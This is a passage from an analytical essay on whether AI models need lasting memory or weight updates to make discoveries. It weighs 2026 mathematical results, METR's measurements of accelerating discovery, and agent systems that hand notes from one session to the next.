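None of the papers on these four methods reports results from anything close to a frontier model. The largest model tested had about eight billion weights, while some openly available models have around a trillion. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* said in 2026 that no frontier model could yet learn in its weights during use. If Lampinen is right about scale, forgetting may be less of a problem in larger models, and the special methods may matter less. But an expensive model is riskier to update, because a bad update can do more damage and the company has to test much more before it can trust the result.

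Some companies already train their models on data from use. Cursor, which makes a coding program, has reported that it trains its Composer model on users' sessions and can produce an improved version as often as every five hours. This is ordinary retraining on a short cycle, and all users share the resulting model.

The start-up Engram (not the MIT research system of the same name) wants to give each team its own model. Its co-founder Jessy Lin led the work on sparse memory fine-tuning. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, she and her co-founder, Dan Biderman, say that they train add-ons on a team's documents and conversations, and that they are working with Notion, Microsoft and Harvey. Biderman says a model trained this way can answer some questions in 100 tokens when the best frontier models would use 100,000. It is plausible that such a model would use far fewer tokens,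 because a model that has learned who runs a project doesn't have to search the files to find out. But the founders make these claims in an interview on an investor's website, and they give no measurements of how accurate the answers are or how much the models forget.

The founders don't expect weights to replace notes. Biderman compares notes to a person's sticky notes, which are worth keeping even though the person remembers some of the work the next day. They think the hard part is deciding what to train into the weights and what to leave outside. For example, a fact that changes every week probably belongs in a file.

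### Turning use into training examples

Even a perfect update method would need good training examples, and nobody has a reliable way to make them from the records of an agent's work, which don't come with a list of facts to learn. The experiments above mostly avoided this problem. Lin and colleagues started with trivia questions whose answers they knew, rewrote each one as a statement and trained the model on paraphrases of it. Charakorn and colleagues used documents with generated questions.

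The transcript of Friday's session contains the bad fix, the crash, several guesses about the cause and perhaps a remark from the user. A model trained only to predict this text would become more likely to suggest the bad fix, because the text contains it. Somebody has to pick out what was worth learning, such as that the fix fails in this program, and leave out the rest. They also have to decide how widely the lesson applies. If it is too broad, the model starts to distrust a fix that works almost everywhere, as in the example with two weights.

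A passing test or a complaint from the user gives some guidance, but many sessions end without either. The user may accept a poor answer because checking it would take too long. Jessy Lin says much of what people do at work is ambiguous, so it is hard to say what makes a result good. This is Greenblatt's problem of self-verification again, and a mistake in the weights is harder to remove than one in a file.

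Tandon and colleagues suggest a model could train on its own filtered or rephrased version of what it has read, instead of the raw text. That might help, but it depends on the model selecting the right things to keep, as an agent must when it writes notes.

### What the forgetting tests measure

Most of these experiments test whether a model can learn some facts and still answer questions it could answer before. They don't test whether learning compounds. For example, the trivia facts in the sparse memory experiment are unrelated, so a model could learn all 1,000 perfectly and be no better at learning the next 1,000.

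Even the test with two languages has this limitation. Manchu and Kalamang are unrelated, so knowing one gives little help in learning the other, and the test can show only whether learning the second damages knowledge of the first. A better test of cumulative learning would replace Kalamang with Xibe, a close relative of Manchu. Researchers could train one copy of a model on Manchu and then Xibe, and another only on Xibe. If the first copy needed fewer examples to learn Xibe, its knowledge of Manchu would have helped.

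But the earlier learning might only have saved time. To test for compounding, researchers would need material in which each stage uses ideas from the one before, such as the chapters of a textbook on an invented field. One copy of the model would update its weights after each chapter. A second would keep its original weights and have all the chapters in its context, and a third would get only the last chapter. The researchers would then give all three copies problems that no chapter solves. If the first copy solved problems that the other two couldn't, even with plenty of time, that would be direct evidence for Byrnes's view that building on new ideas requires new weights.

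## Have models without lasting memory made large discoveries?

Models with fixed weights have been working on problems whose solutions are not in any textbook. In early 2025 the AI researcher Cole Wyeth wrote that language models had "never done anything important". He said they had proved no theorem that anyone cared about and produced no new scientific insight, although they had memorised more than any person could. Gwern's puzzle about missing breakthroughs was much the same. If Wyeth's claim were still true, models would seem to lack something essential to discovery, and lasting memory would be an obvious candidate.

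Abram Demski, who works on AI safety, asked whether anyone knew of a counterexample. His best candidate was a rumour about a chemist who couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work. A language model reportedly explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change that fixed it, and the chemist couldn't find the idea published anywhere. Wyeth told another reader that proving an open conjecture would count, as long as nobody had constructed the conjecture for the purpose. But he also said the standard was "conceptual knowledge production", which is harder to meet because a model might settle an old question just by combining known methods very well.

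### Open problems in mathematics

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

Cade Metz reports in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* that in January 2026 OpenAI and a start-up called Harmonic said their systems had together solved an Erdős problem, though some mathematicians thought the solution was close to earlier human work. In May OpenAI published a model's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical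 computer science* lists five later papers by mathematicians that build on this disproof.

The ten advances came out in August, from an internal version of the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The tokens used to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at an earlier model's prices. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean so that a computer could check it. According to Scientific American, experts who read the paper closely found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without properly citing them. This weakens the claim that the results are original, but it doesn't make the proofs any less valid.

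One of the ten results shows that non-sofic groups exist, a central open question in group theory. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes a claim that two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, have now proved this in ordinary chats. If so, the result didn't depend on a special harness or a store of notes. But those models seem to have done it after the announcement, and knowing that such groups exist makes a proof much easier to find.

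### Three hours and one prompt

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Citing Scientific American, The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

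If that is right, the agents carried nothing from one session to the next. Each agent had only what it learned in training, its prompt, and what it worked out in a few hours. The argument from accumulation is consistent with insights that fit in a single session, but few people in 2025 would have expected so much open mathematics to fit in one.

Outsiders can't yet confirm how the model did it. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat claims about solving problems with one agent in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, and a prompt can contain a lot of help, such as a partial result or the name of a method to try.

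The proofs are easier to check than the way the model found them, but much of the checking remains to be done. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version, which is about 156 of the 372 if each family has one main result. OpenAI warns that some of the others may contain errors. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the result is new or useful.

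Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that a sign error in one of the three invalidated a construction that the other two relied on. So some of the model's results do use others, although it is unclear whether a later session read the first manuscript or one session produced all three. When results build on each other, one error can invalidate several, much as a wrong lesson in an agent's memory store can lead to more.

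Results were more modest in an outside test by Epoch AI, which gave GPT-6 Astra 68 open Erdős problems and a set budget for each run. The model solved two, or about 3 per cent. OpenAI's 372 families from 4,000 problems would be about 9 per cent if each family answered one problem. The two figures come from different models and different problems, and OpenAI chose its own problems, but both suggest that a model fails at most open problems. A company that can afford thousands of attempts will still collect many successes, and the model needs no memory for this because each attempt is separate.

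### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI's best-known result took far more than one agent. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's laws of motion to fluids, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that such a breakdown can happen when a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents got there:

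1. On 1 September, OpenAI researchers set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems, along with some easier ones. Different groups got different versions of each problem, so that some tried to prove a statement and others to disprove it.
2. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. They showed that this simpler system can break down even with no outside force.
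3. The researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and put the Euler solution in the agents' prompts.
4. The groups tried different approaches. After a while the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.
5. During the run, the researchers switched the agents to a further trained version of the model.
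6. On 5 September, a group of around 10,000 agents found the proof, 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

The system used one of its own discoveries to reach a larger one, which is an example of compounding. The later agents received the Euler solution as text, so it didn't have to be trained into their weights. If the Euler group started at the beginning of the 88 hours, the Navier–Stokes agents had its solution for at most about 38 of them.

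OpenAI didn't test whether the Navier–Stokes groups needed the Euler result. After that result, the groups also got more agents and a better model, and any of these changes could have made the difference. A fair test would give another 10,000 agents the same model and the same time, but not the Euler solution. That would be expensive, since Metz estimates that the run probably cost millions of dollars.

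The agents also produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, or an average of 13 million each if 10,000 agents did all the work. That is more than a session can normally hold. Unless the unreleased model has a far larger context window than current products, many agents must have dropped or condensed what they had written earlier. They sent one another 2.7 million messages, so if one agent lost an idea, another might still have it.

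In this run, people did part of the remembering. Dan Roberts, an OpenAI researcher, told Metz that the staff were like "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups". The staff decided when to collect ideas, which problem should get more agents and which earlier result to pass on. The agents therefore had human help in deciding what to keep, which is the hardest part of using notes.

Independent checks have mostly gone well but aren't finished. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) says the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version doesn't match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's, and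 that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Institute has called the problem "apparently" solved, pending its own long review.

### The people behind the long projects

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been studying related equations for almost a year when OpenAI started. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, says that they used Claude and Codex extensively and had a breakthrough on 15 August. But the two mathematicians worked on the project throughout, and could remember in August what they had tried the previous autumn.

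Their project may have helped OpenAI's agents. Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and that the proofs differ significantly. It thinks anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but can't rule this out. If the data did help, some of what the pair learned over the year could have reached the agents through the models' weights.

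In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had completed another project left unfinished for decades, by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. This is half of another Millennium problem. On 10 November five outside physicists, whom OpenAI had asked to assess the work, said they were satisfied that the Lean version, about a million lines of code, proves the right statement. They don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

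The proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated. He believes that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. The model therefore completed an enormous amount of work by reading and extending an approach that a person had already published.

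On 20 November Alpöge claimed an even more famous result, announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered it towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he wrote, and supplied key steps that he doesn't yet fully understand.

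Reports disagree about whether anyone outside the team has confirmed the proof. That article says nobody else had yet reported checking that the Lean code correctly states the problem, though the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was 98 or 99 per cent sure the proof was right. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says specialists had certified it. Either way, the proof relied on a mathematician's judgement about which direction to take as well as a model's speed, so it is weak evidence about what a model can do on its own.

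### Where discovery has sped up

A few famous results can give a misleading impression of how much models contribute overall. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, looked for changes in the overall rate of discovery, whether by people or AI. It found a sharp rise in reports of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use.

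| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 times |
| OpenSSL (encrypts data) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 10.9 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

AI's share of the rise varies a lot. In cURL and OpenSSL, most of the extra reports credit AI or a company that uses it to find flaws. Only 11 per cent of the Firefox reports and 1.3 per cent of Microsoft's do, though people may not always mention that they used a model. Reports of flaws that attackers have used grew much more slowly.

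METR found some acceleration in mathematics but had trouble measuring it. The number of new combinatorics preprints roughly doubled between January and July 2026, but that may only mean that papers have become easier to write. Models helped solve three problems from five well-known lists during the year, including the Jacobian conjecture, to which Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample. METR calls this weak evidence. Its data end before the Navier–Stokes result and the 722 manuscripts, so an update would probably show a larger rise.

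METR found no clear acceleration in optimization, meaning making algorithms faster or more efficient. It examined seven long-running records, such as the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard. AI has contributed to two of them. In one, a company's system cut the record for training an image classifier by about 23 per cent, but people had made gains of that size before.

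The argument from accumulation may explain less of this pattern than it seems to. A model can find a flaw in OpenSSL without knowing about any other flaw, and a company can run thousands of such searches at once, whereas a new speed record has to build on many earlier improvements. But in a public competition, a fresh session can often start from the current record-holder's code. It then lacks only the record of what people tried and abandoned, which somebody could also keep in notes.

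METR suggests several other explanations. People may have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities, models may be better at finding them, and AI companies may keep their own algorithmic discoveries secret. METR also had AI agents collect and analyse the data, and warns that mistakes probably remain. Still, the comparison shows that discoveries have sped up most when they take few resources, are separate from one another and are easy to check. This fits Greenblatt's emphasis on checking at least as well as it fits the argument about memory.

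### Two rejected results

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported a test in a field where a program can't check the answer. They gave agents two research questions about AI that other researchers had already worked on. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results.

Missing memory is probably not the main reason. An agent that kept losing track of its work would probably repeat experiments, forget its settings or leave the code unfinished, but these agents got the engineering done. They seem to have been weaker at deciding what would count as a good answer, a weakness Greenblatt also found in his own projects.

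The original authors also had the advantage of having spent a long time with the question, so a competent outsider might have failed to satisfy them too. To find out whether memory was the problem, researchers could give one set of agents the authors' notes, including their failed attempts, and give another set only the question. If the authors accepted only the first set's work, the agents had lacked the history they needed. If the authors rejected both, better memory would not have helped. Two projects would still be too few to settle the matter.

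### Agents that hand over their research

Some systems carry findings between sessions on their own. A group at MIT built one, called Engram, after its earlier agent, Glia, had trouble with long projects. Glia designs computer systems by forming hypotheses and running experiments in a single session. As its context filled up, its reasoning got worse, and well before the context was full, it began to forget why it had tried things.

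Engram uses a series of agents, each starting with an empty context window. *Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research* explains that each agent first reads a short Research Digest, which records what earlier agents tried, what failed and why, and what to do next. The agent can look up details in an Archive of code, scores and logs. Before it stops, it adds its results to the Archive and its interpretation of them to the Digest.

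In one test, the agents had to find the cheapest way to copy a large dataset from one cloud region to many others within a time limit. The obvious method is to find a cheap tree of links that reaches every destination. A published design by human experts does better by writing the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which lets a computer choose all the links together. A variable in the program might be 1 if the data uses a certain link and 0 if it doesn't. The full program is too slow to solve, so it needs careful simplification.

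One run went as follows:

1. The agents began with a good tree method, which cost $772.
2. The next agent tried a mixed-integer program, and the cost rose to $1,104.
3. Another attempt failed, and the agent reported that it saw "no opportunities".
4. A new agent read in the Digest why the second one had tried this approach. It left out many of the possible links so that a computer could solve the program, and the cost fell to $644.

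A search that kept only the cheapest design so far would have dropped the idea at the second step. Engram recorded the reason for trying it, and a later agent used it to achieve a 17 per cent saving. Engram's notes may be more useful than the stored lessons that Wang and colleagues tested, because all of Engram's agents work on the same problem, so an explanation of the last failure is nearly always relevant.

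Over ten runs, Engram's average cost was $662, compared with $706 for Glia and $626 for the human design. This is the closest thing to a comparison with memory removed, but it isn't strict because Engram also had many fresh starts, which can help by themselves. The missing control is a series of Glia agents that each start with an empty context, get no Digest, and together use the same number of experiments. If their best design also cost about $662, the handover would have added nothing.

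With a stronger model, GPT-5.2, Engram averaged $622 and found a type of solution that the experts had not used. The result is new but saves only $4. Notes also seem to help on some problems but not others. On three of six further systems tasks, Engram clearly beat OpenEvolve, a search method that keeps code and scores but not the reasoning behind them. On the other three, their scores were almost identical.

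In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start with a simple program built around a language model whose weights never change. One part of the program does a task, and another part rewrites the code of both, including its own. A harness tests each new version and adds it to an archive, from which it picks the parents of later versions. The harness tends to favour versions that score well and have had few working offspring. The first version had no built-in memory system, but later ones developed lasting memory and ways of tracking their own performance.

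After 100 rounds, the best versions predicted whether a conference would accept a research paper with a median score of 0.71, compared with 0.63 for an existing system. The starting version scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from correcting the format.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each version replaced the one before, the median score on new papers stayed at zero. On a second task, designing rewards to train a robot, the median was 0.116, compared with 0.372 with the archive. This is good evidence that the system needed its older versions. But each version still inherited its parent's code, including any memory store, so the experiment doesn't show what the store contributed.

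Zhang and colleagues' test of transfer comes closer to measuring compounding. They took versions of their system that had learned to improve themselves while working on paper reviews and robot tasks, and had them build graders for math Olympiad solutions. In 50 rounds these versions produced much better graders, while the starting version typically produced no improvement. Nearly all of the benefit came from the part that rewrites code, not the part that had done the earlier tasks. So earlier learning let the system make a gain that the same model couldn't make from scratch in the same number of rounds. The starting version might still have caught up with more rounds, and some of its trouble was again with the format of the answers. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't yet establish improvement that keeps speeding up.

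### One result and a research programme

The stronger version of the argument from accumulation, that a model can't reach any large result without lasting memory, has failed, at least in mathematics. Models have now settled several long-standing open questions that nobody made up to test them, apparently in single sessions of a few hours, so they have met Wyeth's first standard several times. It is less clear whether they have met the second. The unit-distance disproof was fruitful enough for mathematicians to use, but the Yang–Mills proof mostly carries out another person's programme.

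Mathematics is also the field where models without lasting memory were most likely to make large discoveries, for the reason Sutton gave. A biologist has to wait for each experiment, and may need the results of many earlier ones to know what to try. The successes in mathematics give us little evidence about whether a model could do that kind of work if it started fresh each time.

The weaker version is that a model needs lasting memory for a long research programme, in which each year's questions come from the previous year's answers. Nothing here refutes it. The Navier–Stokes agents worked for less than four days, and people chose which of their findings to pass on. In the longer efforts, the continuity came from Balaban's papers or from two mathematicians who stayed with a problem for a year. Engram and *Hyperagents* show that a system can provide some of its own continuity while its weights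 stay fixed, but only on tasks where a program can quickly score each attempt.

The other half of the Yang–Mills problem, proving that the theory has a "mass gap", would be a good test. A mass gap means that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten thinks a model would have no earlier work like Balaban's to draw on, and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off". A system would probably have to develop its own techniques over many sessions and remember why its early attempts failed.
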